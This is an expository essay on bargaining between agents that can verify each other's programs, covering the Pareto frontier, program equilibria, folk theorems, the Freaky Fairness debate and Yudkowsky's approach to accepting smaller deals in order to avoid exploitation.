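# Bargaining outcomes inside the Pareto frontier between agents that can verify each other

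## What do bargaining, the Pareto frontier and mutual verification mean?

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more agents can all gain by acting together and have more than one way to do so. An agent can be a person, company, state or computer program that chooses between actions and prefers some results to others. The agents all want to reach some agreement but disagree about which one. Much of the theory concerns agents that have to guess at each other's intentions and cannot fully rely on each other's promises. A smaller body of work concerns agents that can read each other's decision procedures, and so know before they act what the other will do. Such agents can make binding agreements, but there are reasons to think they would sometimes settle for a deal that both could improve on, and that doing so need not be foolish.

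John Nash gave the bargaining problem its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two people, Bill and Jack, who each own a few objects and have no money, so they can only swap. Nash assigned a value to each object for each person. If Bill gives Jack a book for a pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Both gain more from a larger trade, in which Bill gives the book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives the pen, a toy and a knife. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5. After that, no other trade would make both of them better off. If Bill keeps the ball, for example, his gain rises to 14 but Jack's falls to 4.

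The *feasible set* contains every combination of payoffs that the agents could jointly bring about, including by lottery. The *Pareto frontier*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, consists of the feasible outcomes at which no agent can gain unless another loses. The two larger trades are on the frontier. The swap of book for pen is *inside the frontier*, which means that some other feasible outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none. The *disagreement point* is the payoffs the agents get if they reach no agreement. For Bill and Jack, that means no trade and a gain of 0 each.

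### Payoffs and their scales

The numbers in such examples are utilities, which represent an agent's preferences and are worked out from its choices between lotteries. Nash, who took this method from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, described a Mr. Smith who knows that a coin toss will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. If Smith can consistently rank gambles like this alongside sure things, we can assign a number to each outcome so that he always prefers the option with the higher average.

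Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes X, Y and Z from worst to best, and finds Y exactly as good as a lottery with a 1/3 chance of Z and a 2/3 chance of X. The utilities 0, 1 and 3 fit this preference, because 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1. The utilities −1, 1 and 5 also fit, because 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × (−1) = 1. The online essay *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives these two sets of numbers as an example of one utility function in two notations, since doubling the first set and subtracting 1 yields the second. In general, if *u* describes an agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, which is the same kind of conversion as between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

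Whether a deal gives two agents equal utility depends on the scale used for each agent. If a deal gives them 12 each, multiplying the second agent's utilities by ten changes this to 12 and 120, although neither agent would choose differently in any situation. Nash remarked that the utility functions in his own example were arbitrary. "Equal shares" therefore has no meaning, and neither does the statement that Bill gains more than Jack, unless somebody adds a way of comparing one agent's satisfaction with another's. Measuring shares in money doesn't solve the problem, since two people who split a hundred dollars evenly may care very differently about fifty dollars.

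The choice of utility scale for each agent does not affect which outcomes lie on the frontier, because the frontier depends only on how each agent ranks the outcomes.

### Four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, used the following payoffs in the post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

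| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Agent 1 gets more by defecting, whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for agent 2, so both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

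Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices where no agent can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write this condition as an inequality. If *a*₁\* and *a*₂\* are the two agents' actions, then *u*₁(*a*₁\*, *a*₂\*) must be at least as large as *u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂\*) for every other action *a*₁ available to agent 1, and the same must hold for agent 2 with the roles exchanged. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for anyone, and this one leaves both agents worse off than mutual cooperation would.

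Yudkowsky has the agents play four rounds and add up their payoffs. Full cooperation gives (12, 12) and full defection gives (8, 8). Repetition alone does not make the agents cooperate if both know that the fourth round is the last. Both defect in that round because there is no later round to affect. Their third-round moves then cannot change the fourth round, so they defect in the third as well, and the same reasoning applies to the second and first. Without some way of binding themselves, the agents end at (8, 8), which makes it the natural disagreement point. Each agent can also guarantee itself at least 8 by defecting in every round, whatever the other does.

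On a graph with agent 1's total on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis, the feasible set is a long, thin diamond. Its lower left corner is (8, 8) and its upper right corner is (12, 12). The other two corners are (0, 20), where agent 1 always cooperates and agent 2 always defects, and (20, 0), where they do the reverse. The frontier consists of the two upper edges, which meet at (12, 12).

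The slope of those edges comes straight from the table. Start from full cooperation and let agent 2 defect in some of the rounds while agent 1 goes on cooperating. Each such round costs agent 1 three units and brings agent 2 two more. One defection gives (9, 14), two give (6, 16), three (3, 18) and four (0, 20). All of these lie on the line

*u*₂ = 20 − (2/3)*u*₁.

Lotteries over these points give the average payoffs between them. If a coin toss decides whether agent 2 defects in the last round, the average payoffs are (10.5, 13), halfway between (12, 12) and (9, 14). The other upper edge is the mirror image, from (12, 12) through (14, 9) to (20, 0).

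No feasible outcome lies above the line. In a single round, twice agent 1's payoff plus three times agent 2's is 15 if both cooperate, 15 if only agent 1 cooperates, and 10 otherwise. Over four rounds the sum is therefore at most 60, and the line is where 2*u*₁ + 3*u*₂ = 60. Yudkowsky mentions (11, 13) as a deal that agent 2 might consider fair, but its sum is 61, so four rounds cannot produce it. The outcome (10.5, 13) gives agent 2 the same payoff and is feasible. Two rounds of mutual cooperation and two of mutual defection give (10, 10), with a sum of 50. That outcome is well inside the frontier, and both agents would do better at (12, 12).

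Whether the total utility falls or rises between (12, 12) and (9, 14) depends on how the agents' utilities are scaled. It falls from 24 to 23 on the original scales, but rises from 36 to 37 if agent 2's utility is counted double. The lower total therefore doesn't show that (9, 14) is wasteful. The symmetry of the game supports (12, 12) better than the equality of the two numbers does, since exchanging the agents' roles leaves the table unchanged. Bill and Jack's situation lacks this symmetry, as do those of most real bargainers.

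### Agents that know each other's programs

In this literature, mutual verification means that each agent knows the other's program, the full instructions that determine its behaviour, and can make its own behaviour depend on those instructions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied a game of this kind, now usually called a *program game*. Each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and produces an action. The two actions determine the players' payoffs.

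Each player now chooses which program to submit, so equilibrium is defined over programs. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. The programs must also halt, and two programs that each begin by running the other would never finish. Tennenholtz avoided this by allowing only programs without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) mentions another solution, which is to count a program that never halts as having defected.

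Tennenholtz's main example is a one-instruction program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. It relies on an idea he credited to von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare.

In the four-round game, the instruction becomes "cooperate in every round if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect in every round". If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate throughout, and each player gets 12. If player 2 instead submits a program that differs by even one character, player 1's program defects in all four rounds. Player 2 then gets 2 for each round in which its program defects and 0 for each round in which it cooperates, so it can get at most 8. Since 8 is less than 12, player 2 has no reason to change, and the same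 holds for player 1.

In the ordinary game, a player can gain by switching to defection because the other player still cooperates. In the program game, the switch also ends the other's cooperation. However, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues show that any equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomise carries over to programs that ignore their input.

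The identical-program rule cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that slightly different versions of it, written in separate communities, will defect against each other even though their programmers wanted the same thing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that identical code is unnecessary. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, two programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate exactly when it can prove that the other cooperates, even if they are in different programming languages. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) proved a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed, sufficiently large length. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised such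 programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

It is hard to prove how the other program will behave when it is, say, a large neural network. For such cases, Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate the other program and respond to what it does. At each stage, there is a small chance that a program acts without simulating the other, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

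Complete access is an idealisation. Critch and colleagues consider companies that read each other's bylaws as well as software that reads software, and in either case an agent often won't see everything. The idealisation is useful for studying bargaining because it removes the most familiar explanations of failure. Neither agent can bluff about what its program will do, or promise one thing and do another.

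### What agents that verify each other still disagree about

With those explanations ruled out, an efficient agreement looks easy to reach. Suppose that two agents are about to settle at (10, 10). Either could propose programs that cooperate in all four rounds and defect against anything else. Both would gain by accepting, and neither would have to trust the other. Nash's theory assumes that the solution of a bargaining problem cannot be a point if another feasible point is better for both parties. Yudkowsky likewise starts from the idea that rational agents who know each other's source code should reach the frontier, since they would otherwise forgo available gains.

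That argument gives the agents a reason to leave any point inside the frontier, but it doesn't determine which point on the frontier they should choose. The frontier contains infinitely many outcomes between (8, 14⅔) and (14⅔, 8), all at least as good for both agents as disagreement. Along this stretch, whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

The ability to verify doesn't pick out a point on the frontier either. The method that stabilises (12, 12) also stabilises (9, 14). Suppose both agents submit a program under which agent 1 cooperates in all four rounds and agent 2 defects only in the last, and which always defects against any other program. Agent 1 gets 9, and could get at most 8 by submitting something else. Both deals are therefore equilibria, but agent 1 prefers (12, 12) and agent 2 prefers (9, 14). There are formal rules for choosing a point on the frontier, such as Nash's, but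 two agents may favour different rules for the same reason that they favour different points.

Yudkowsky's example begins from this conflict. Agent 1 runs agent 2's code and finds that agent 2 will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if agent 1 cooperates in all four. Agent 1 gets 9 by accepting and 8 by refusing. If agent 2 learns from agent 1's code that agent 1 will refuse, agent 2 defects in every round, and both finish with 8 even though each knew exactly what the other would do.

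## Can agents that read each other's code settle inside the frontier?

A deal inside the frontier can be an equilibrium between agents that read each other's code. One example in the four-round game is (10, 10), which is worse for both agents than (12, 12). Suppose both agents submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate in the first two rounds and defect in the last two. Otherwise defect in all four." Each then gets 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. As with the fully cooperative programs, an agent that submits anything else gets at most 8, so neither can gain by changing its program alone.

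This holds even if agent 2 wants to improve the deal for both. It could submit a program that cooperates in all four rounds, hoping that agent 1's program will too. But agent 1's program would defect in all four rounds because the text is unfamiliar, leaving agent 2 with 0. The threat that deters cheating therefore also deters either agent from trying to reach (12, 12) alone.

### The folk theorem for program games

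The same construction supports many other outcomes. Which ones depends on each agent's *security level*, the payoff it can secure however hard the others try to hold it down. For agent 1, facing one other agent, this is

*v*₁ = min over *s*₂ of [ max over *s*₁ of *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂) ],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the agents' strategies, which may involve chance. Agent 2 looks for the strategy that leaves agent 1 worst off, given that agent 1 will make the best of it. Agent 1's security level in the four-round game is 8, because agent 2 can hold it to that by defecting throughout.

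In some games an agent has to randomise to reach its security level. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe a trend setter and a copier who each choose between two styles. The trend setter gets 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match, while the copier gets 1 if they differ and 3 if they match. (Either can also give way altogether, which doesn't affect the calculation.) A copier that knows the trend setter's choice can match it and hold the trend setter to 1. If the trend setter tosses a coin, it gets 2 on average whichever style the copier picks. The copier can also hold it to 2 by tossing a coin, so the trend setter's security level is 2.

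Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its security level. Game theorists call a result of this form a *folk theorem* because the version for repeated games was well known among them before anyone published it.

The proof generalises the (10, 10) example. Take any feasible pair of payoffs (*x*₁, *x*₂) in which *x*₁ is at least *v*₁ and *x*₂ is at least *v*₂. Both agents can submit the same program, which plays its agent's part in producing those payoffs if the other program is identical, and otherwise plays the strategy that holds the other agent to its security level. The program can look up which player it is acting for, so the same text works for both agents even if their parts differ. If both submit it, they get *x*₁ and *x*₂. If only agent 1 submits something else, it gets at most *v*₁,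 which is no more than *x*₁, so it gains nothing. The same is true of agent 2.

No equilibrium can give an agent less than its security level, *v*. With two players, an agent getting less than *v* could switch to a program that ignores the other's text and plays the strategy that guarantees *v*.

In the four-round game, the equilibrium payoffs fill a kite-shaped region with corners at (8, 8), (14⅔, 8), (12, 12) and (8, 14⅔). Only the two upper edges of the kite are on the frontier. At every other point, including (10, 10), both agents could do better under a different deal, but neither can gain by deviating on its own.

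### Lotteries and differently written programs

Tennenholtz's version of the theorem has a gap, because his programs randomise separately. Kalai and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which two players can each fight or give way:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If a single coin toss decides who gives way, each player gets 5 on average. Without a shared coin, the players sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. If each fights with probability *p*, each expects 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 3⅛ when *p* = 5/8. Kalai and colleagues report the same maximum for the version with styles. So players who can only randomise separately can't share the gains equally without ending up well inside the frontier, no matter how much they agree on.

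Their own theorem closes the gap for two-player games. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1, a proposed lottery, and a fall-back action. If the proposed lotteries match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which gives 0.3. If the lottery has player 1 fight and player 2 give way whenever the fractional part is below 0.5, they do so here. If either player picks its number uniformly at random, the fractional part is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the other player can't bias the draw. If the proposed lotteries differ, both play their fall-back actions, which each has drawn beforehand from the strategy that holds the other to its security level.

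With this device, any feasible outcome, including a lottery, can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least their security level. Each player can also decline to commit and play the original game.

Bad equilibria can also arise when programs respond to each other's behaviour instead of comparing texts, a rather artificial trick in which an extra space sets off the punishment. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for programs that respond to behaviour. Each program uses a shared sequence of random numbers to determine how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game to simulate. It simulates all the programs in those rounds, including itself, and bases its action on what they did.

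Such a program can play its part in an agreement until someone departs from it, and then keep that player's payoff low. It treats programs that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs. If the programs share a source of randomness, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player strictly more than its security level, including (10, 10) in the four-round game. Cooper and colleagues also showed that without shared randomness, programs based on simulation can't reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. That limit doesn't specifically exclude inefficient deals.

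### Deals worse than mutual defection

Only the security level limits how bad an equilibrium can be, and it can be very low. If each agent in the four-round game also has a third action, "wreck", which yields 0 for both agents in that round whatever the other does, then either agent can hold the other to 0 by wrecking every round. Each agent's security level therefore falls from 8 to 0.

Suppose both agents submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, defect in the first two rounds and wreck the last two. Otherwise wreck all four." Each gets 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4. An agent that submits any other program gets 0, so (4, 4) is an equilibrium. Both agents would get 8 if they defected in every round, which requires no agreement and is still an equilibrium of the game with the new action.

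Unlike the threat behind (10, 10), this one would lower agent 1's own payoff if carried out. Defecting is the best reply to an agent that defects, so agent 1 loses nothing by following through on a threat to defect. If it wrecks instead, it gets 0 per round rather than 2. A person who had made such a threat might well back down once it had failed. Agent 1's program won't, because agent 1 has already submitted it, and agent 2's program can confirm this by reading the code. The same ability to commit that makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore also makes ruinous threats believable.

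The new action enlarges the region of equilibrium payoffs to nine times its former area, so it now covers everything between (0, 0), (20, 0), (12, 12) and (0, 20). In *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one speaker concludes that a punishment option makes more bad equilibria possible without adding good ones. That is nearly right here. The option adds no outcome that both agents prefer to (12, 12), but it adds lopsided outcomes on the frontier, such as (3, 18), which agent 1 would previously have refused because it could secure 8.

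The dialogue gives another example. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings. They all want it as low as possible, yet in one equilibrium everyone chooses 99. If anyone chooses less, everyone chooses 100 in the next round, and a prisoner who refuses to join in this punishment triggers another round of it. A prisoner who turns the dial to 30 for one round lowers the temperature to 98.31, a gain of 0.69 degrees, but the next round is at 100, a loss of 1 degree. A prisoner who keeps the dial at 30 for good gets 99.3 in every later round, which is still worse than 99. This is a repeated game without programs, but the threat works in the same way.

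Several readers objected that nobody would punish someone for making the room cooler. The objection is fair, and one can also ask why agent 1 would write a (10, 10) program, which defects against an offer of full cooperation.

### Which equilibrium would the agents choose?

The folk theorem identifies the outcomes that agents would have no individual reason to leave if they were already there. It doesn't show whether they would ever get there, so a proof that (4, 4) is stable gives no reason to expect that outcome.

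In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a co-author of Cooper and colleagues' paper, said that researchers usually look for good program equilibria, since the point of the set-up was to escape mutual defection. The same set-up also allows bad equilibria. Kalai and colleagues titled a working-paper version of their article *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. Their theorem shows that commitments can lead to efficiency, but the same proof applies to any feasible outcome above the security levels, including inefficient ones.

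In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's program must also be a best reply to the program the other actually submits. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) points out that work on program games has mostly studied equilibria and has paid less attention to players who fail to coordinate on one. The programs can read each other, but whoever writes them has to choose before seeing what the others have written.

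Kalai and colleagues discuss this problem with the example of an estate agent's office with a large stack of possible contracts. A buyer and a seller can each sign any contract, but a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. If the sale benefits both, there are many equilibria. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine the two picking the same contract without talking, but think it fairly likely after a conversation, even a non-binding one. This is plausible, and it makes (4, 4) look far-fetched for agents that can talk first. It is weaker evidence that they would sign an efficient contract, since the example doesn't address which contract they would agree on.

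Restricting the programs that agents may submit can also remove bad equilibria. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who play a Prisoner's Dilemma through lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse can also go without a lawyer. Among these options, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative and is sometimes better. Two tough lawyers are still an equilibrium, but neither spouse has a good reason to hire one. No available lawyer insists on half-hearted cooperation and punishes anything else, so an outcome like (10, 10) can't arise.

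Kalai and colleagues suggest that designing commitments that yield only efficient outcomes, or only fair ones, may be desirable. In a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) claims to prove that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, and contrasts this with Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem. The two results are compatible because Xiong asks what a designer could achieve by choosing the protocol. Agents that are free to write their own programs have no such designer, so they would first have to agree on a protocol, and they may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the deal.

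### Could the agents switch together?

The more direct reply is that two agents at (10, 10) could together switch to the pair of programs that yields (12, 12), and each would gain 2. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out such joint gains, because it requires only that neither player can gain by changing programs alone.

*Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* surveys several equilibrium concepts that account for joint changes of strategy. The most demanding is Robert Aumann's *strong Nash equilibrium*, in which no group of players of any size can change strategies together so that every member gains. The ordinary one-round Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection fails because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together, and mutual cooperation fails because either player would gain by defecting alone.

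*Coalition-proof* equilibrium, due to Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, is less demanding. It disregards a joint change if some of the agents who made it would then want to deviate from it. Mutual defection passes this test in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, since a joint switch to cooperation wouldn't last. In the program game the switch would last, because the new programs enforce it, so the outcome (10, 10) fails both tests. Being able to read each other's code makes bad deals stable against individual changes, but it also makes better deals available to any pair of agents that can act together.

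That is the best argument for expecting efficiency, and a serious one. But for two agents, requiring that no joint improvement remain is the same as requiring that the outcome be on the frontier. Adopting strong Nash equilibrium as the standard therefore assumes efficiency, and we would still need a reason to think the agents will meet that standard.

The agents could fail to switch together because they disagree about where to go. Both would gain by moving from (10, 10) to any point on the frontier strictly between (10, 13⅓) and (13⅓, 10), but agent 1 would like to be near (13⅓, 10) and agent 2 near (10, 13⅓). The joint switch is therefore itself a bargaining problem, with (10, 10) as the disagreement point. One commenter on the prison dialogue expected cooperation in any game where everyone's interests coincide. That seems right for prisoners who all want 30 degrees, but these two agents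 agree only that (10, 10) is a poor deal.

With more than two players, some of them can break up an inefficient equilibrium by changing their strategies together, without everyone's consent. If *k* prisoners keep their dials at 30 while the rest punish them with 100, the temperature is 100 − 0.7*k*. Two rebels lower it to 98.6, which is better for them than the original equilibrium of 99, so that equilibrium is fragile. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the dialogue, takes up this weakness. An equilibrium at 98 degrees can break only if at least three prisoners rebel, and one at 65 degrees only if at least 51 do. The less extreme the bad outcome, the more prisoners have to act together to escape it.

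Tennenholtz's proof does not rule out deviations by such groups. His program for *n* players checks the others one by one and punishes the first whose text differs. If two players deviate together, the remaining programs punish only one of them.

### "Freaky Fairness" and its rebuttal

*Freaky Fairness*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it, proposes an algorithm for games with any number of players whose payoffs are in money they can transfer to one another. The algorithm calculates the security value of every possible group, which is the total the group can guarantee itself against everyone else. It then compares the other players' programs with its own. If all are exact copies, it plays its part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, and the players divide the money according to the *Shapley value*. A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds to a group's security value by joining,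 averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. If any program differs, the copies hold the outsiders' total payoff to the outsiders' security value.

This works for two players. If the payoffs in the four-round game were dollars, each agent could secure $8 alone, and the two could secure $24 together. The first to join adds $8 and the second adds $16, so each gets the average, $12. Neither agent gains by leaving, since it would get at most $8 alone, and the two can't do better together because their shares already add up to $24.

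cousin_it claimed that for any number of players, universal use of the algorithm was both an equilibrium and Pareto optimal. The proof covered departures by groups, which amounts to a claim of strong Nash equilibrium. It had two steps. A group that departs can't win more than its security value, because the others hold it down. And a group that stays gets at least its security value, because of the way the Shapley value divides the money.

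The second step is false. The rebuttal, *Freaky unfairness*, by benelliott, describes a game in which three players each nominate one player, possibly themselves. Anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. If each player receives one nomination, nobody gets anything. Any two players can secure the whole $300 by nominating one of themselves, but a single player can secure nothing. The second player to join therefore adds the $300 in every order of joining, so the Shapley value gives each player $100. A player who departs alone gets nothing, but two who depart together can take the $300 and get $150 each, and the third can't stop them.

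No other way of sharing the $300 would satisfy every pair. Players 1 and 2 would need at least $300 between them, as would 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Adding these three requirements counts each player twice, so the total would have to be at least $450, but there is only $300. Economists say such a game has an *empty core*, meaning that no division gives every group at least what it could secure for itself.

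In 2011 cousin_it added a note to the original post conceding the mistake. A weaker claim still holds, because everyone using the algorithm is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium with an efficient outcome, as commenters on the rebuttal pointed out and benelliott accepted. With a suitable sharing rule, it is also stable when groups of players deviate together, provided the game's core isn't empty.

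For the other games, benelliott proved the stronger result in the comments that no strong Nash equilibrium exists, whatever programs the players use. At any outcome, some group is getting less than it could secure, so its members can write programs that secure the larger amount and divide it so that they all gain. In the nomination game this can go on indefinitely. From ($100, $100, $100), players 1 and 2 can move to ($150, $150, $0). Player 3 can then offer player 1 a split of ($160, $0, $140), after which player 2 can win over player 3 with ($0, $140, $160). All these outcomes are on the frontier, but two players can upset each of them by changing their programs together, just as they could upset an inefficient outcome.

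## How does accepting a smaller deal protect an agent from exploitation?

Threats can keep two agents at a deal inside the frontier, but they don't explain why an agent would write a program that accepts such a deal. Yudkowsky gives a reason in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He starts with an agent whose partner can read its code and see how little it will accept.

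Suppose agent 1's program in the four-round game accepts (9, 14) because 9 is better than the 8 it would get from mutual defection. Agent 2 reads the program before making an offer. It would get 12 from (12, 12) and 14 from (9, 14), so it proposes (9, 14). Compared with mutual defection, agent 1 gains 1 and agent 2 gains 6. Any other partner that reads the program has the same reason to offer (9, 14) and nothing better for agent 1. If agent 1 would accept anything above 8, partners could push it almost to (8, 14⅔).

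If agent 1's program rejects (9, 14) and defects throughout when agent 2 insists on it, agent 2 gets 8 by insisting and 12 by proposing (12, 12). Agent 2 therefore proposes (12, 12). Compared with accepting (9, 14), agent 1 loses one unit by refusing if its partner insists regardless, but gains three if its partner adjusts its offer. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse. The case for refusing depends on enough partners adjusting.

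### What counts as exploitation

An agent's *fair point* is the outcome on the frontier that it considers fair. Yudkowsky calls an agent *exploitable* if it will accept an outcome that gives it less than its fair point does and gives the other agent more. For example, if agent 1's fair point is (12, 12), accepting (9, 14) makes it exploitable.

Yudkowsky and others at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, wrote a rule for avoiding this on a whiteboard. The rule takes a fair outcome, *N*, as given and has two parts:

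- An agent should do worse than *N* only if its opponent also does worse than *N*.
- If bargaining fails, an agent should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent also does worse than the Nash equilibrium.

If *N* is (12, 12), the first part requires agent 1 to reject (9, 14), because agent 2 would get more than 12. It allows agent 1 to end at (8, 8), where both get less than 12.

Barasz and colleagues use "unexploitable" more narrowly, for an agent that never cooperates when its opponent defects. Over several rounds, agent 1 can fail this narrower test and still satisfy the whiteboard rule. This happens if agent 2 sometimes defects while agent 1 cooperates, but enough rounds of mutual defection bring agent 2's expected total below 12.

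### Deals that are worse than fair for both sides

Refusing unfair offers protects agent 1 from a partner that knowingly asks for more than its fair share, but it works badly when agent 2 sincerely disagrees about what is fair. Agent 2 may think that (12, 12) favours agent 1 too much, and refuse it as firmly as agent 1 refuses (9, 14). If both refuse every deal but their own, they end up with (8, 8).

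Yudkowsky's new observation was that the whiteboard rule doesn't require this. The rule forbids agent 1 to accept less than 12 while agent 2 gets 12 or more, but in many deals between the fair point (12, 12) and disagreement (8, 8), both agents get less than 12. His example is (10, 11), which agent 1 can accept without breaking the rule and which both agents prefer to disagreement.

In this example, agent 2 regards (11, 13) as fair. Four rounds can't produce that outcome, so the calculations below use (10.5, 13) instead. This doesn't affect the argument, because (10, 11) is worse for both agents than either of these outcomes.

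The deal (10, 11) is feasible only through a lottery, because the agents' totals over whole rounds are either equal or differ by a multiple of 5. A lottery with a 20% chance of (9, 14), a 60% chance of (10, 10) and a 20% chance of (11, 11) gives average payoffs of 10 and 11. Both programs would have to commit to the lottery before the draw.

From agent 1's point of view, agent 2 could have had 12 by agreeing to (12, 12), but it claimed more and got 11. A partner that reads agent 1's program learns that claiming more will leave it with less, so agent 1 can accept 10 without encouraging such claims.

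Agent 2 can reason the same way. By its standard, agent 1 was entitled to 10.5, held out for 12 and got 10. Agent 2 got 2 units less than it would have at its own fair point, but it hasn't rewarded agent 1 for holding out. Each agent may think the deal favors the other, and each can accept it without giving future partners a reason to exaggerate.

Yudkowsky turns this into an informal negotiating principle: an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the bargain it considers fair, and it should make that clear. He had not seen anyone recommend this before and asked his readers whether it was already in the literature.

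Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the idea with a simpler game in *Ultimatum Game*, where one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. If it accepts any offer, a proposer that can predict this will offer less than $5. If it rejects every offer below $5, it gets nothing from a proposer that sincerely thinks $4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky suggests that the responder should sometimes accept a low offer, but refuse often enough that the proposer expects to lose by making one. He applies the same reasoning to the proposer, which shouldn't simply give in to a responder that accepts only $9. He presents this as an informal suggestion and says that nobody has derived such a solution from basic principles of decision-making.

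### How two descending lists meet

Yudkowsky proposes that each agent apply the principle by listing the deals it will accept, in descending order. The list begins with the agent's fair point, and each later deal is worse for both agents and more unfair to the list's owner. His example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), where the owner loses two units for each unit the other agent loses. An agent may end its list well before the disagreement point if the deals become too lopsided. If the two lists have no deal in common, the agents end up at the disagreement point.

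Agent 1 could use the same two-to-one steps in the four-round game:

(12, 12), (11, 11.5), (10, 11), (9, 10.5).

Suppose that agent 2 starts from (10.5, 13) and gives up one unit of its own for each quarter-unit that agent 1 loses:

(10.5, 13), (10.25, 12), (10, 11), (9.75, 10).

The lists meet at (10, 11). Two short lists could easily have no entry in common, so one commenter on the post replaced them with functions. An agent's function maps each payoff it might get to the highest payoff it will let the other agent have. Joining the entries in agent 1's list gives *u*₂ = 6 + *u*₁/2, and joining those in agent 2's gives *u*₁ = 7.25 + *u*₂/4. Substituting the first equation into the second gives *u*₁ = 8.75 + *u*₁/8, so *u*₁ = 10 and *u*₂ = 11. As long as both functions are increasing, any point on an agent's own list that is worse for that agent is also worse for the other.

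Agent 2 now changes its claim while agent 1 keeps its list. Each claim below corresponds to a probability that agent 2 defects in the last round, with both agents cooperating otherwise. Agent 2's list always descends in the same proportion.

| Chance that agent 2 defects in the last round | Agent 2's claimed fair point | Deal where the lists meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| ¼ | (11.25, 12.5) | (11, 11.5) |
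| ½ | (10.5, 13) | (10, 11) |
| ¾ | (9.75, 13.5) | (9, 10.5) |
| 1 | (9, 14) | (8, 10) |

The more agent 2 claims, the less it gets. The last row assumes that agent 1's list continues down to 8, where agent 1 gains nothing from an agreement. If the list stops at (9, 10.5), as above, agent 2 gets 8 when it claims (9, 14).

Agent 1 also loses by skewing its list in its own favour. If it started from (12.5, 11.25), which is on the frontier, and kept the same proportions, it would get about 9.7 instead of 10 against the agent 2 that claims (10.5, 13).

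Agent 1 loses more than agent 2 does when it protects itself this way. For each half-unit that agent 2 adds to its claim, agent 2 loses half a unit and agent 1 loses a whole one. Yudkowsky accepts this because the incentive depends on the other agent's payoff falling at each step, even if one's own falls further. This doesn't settle how large each step should be.

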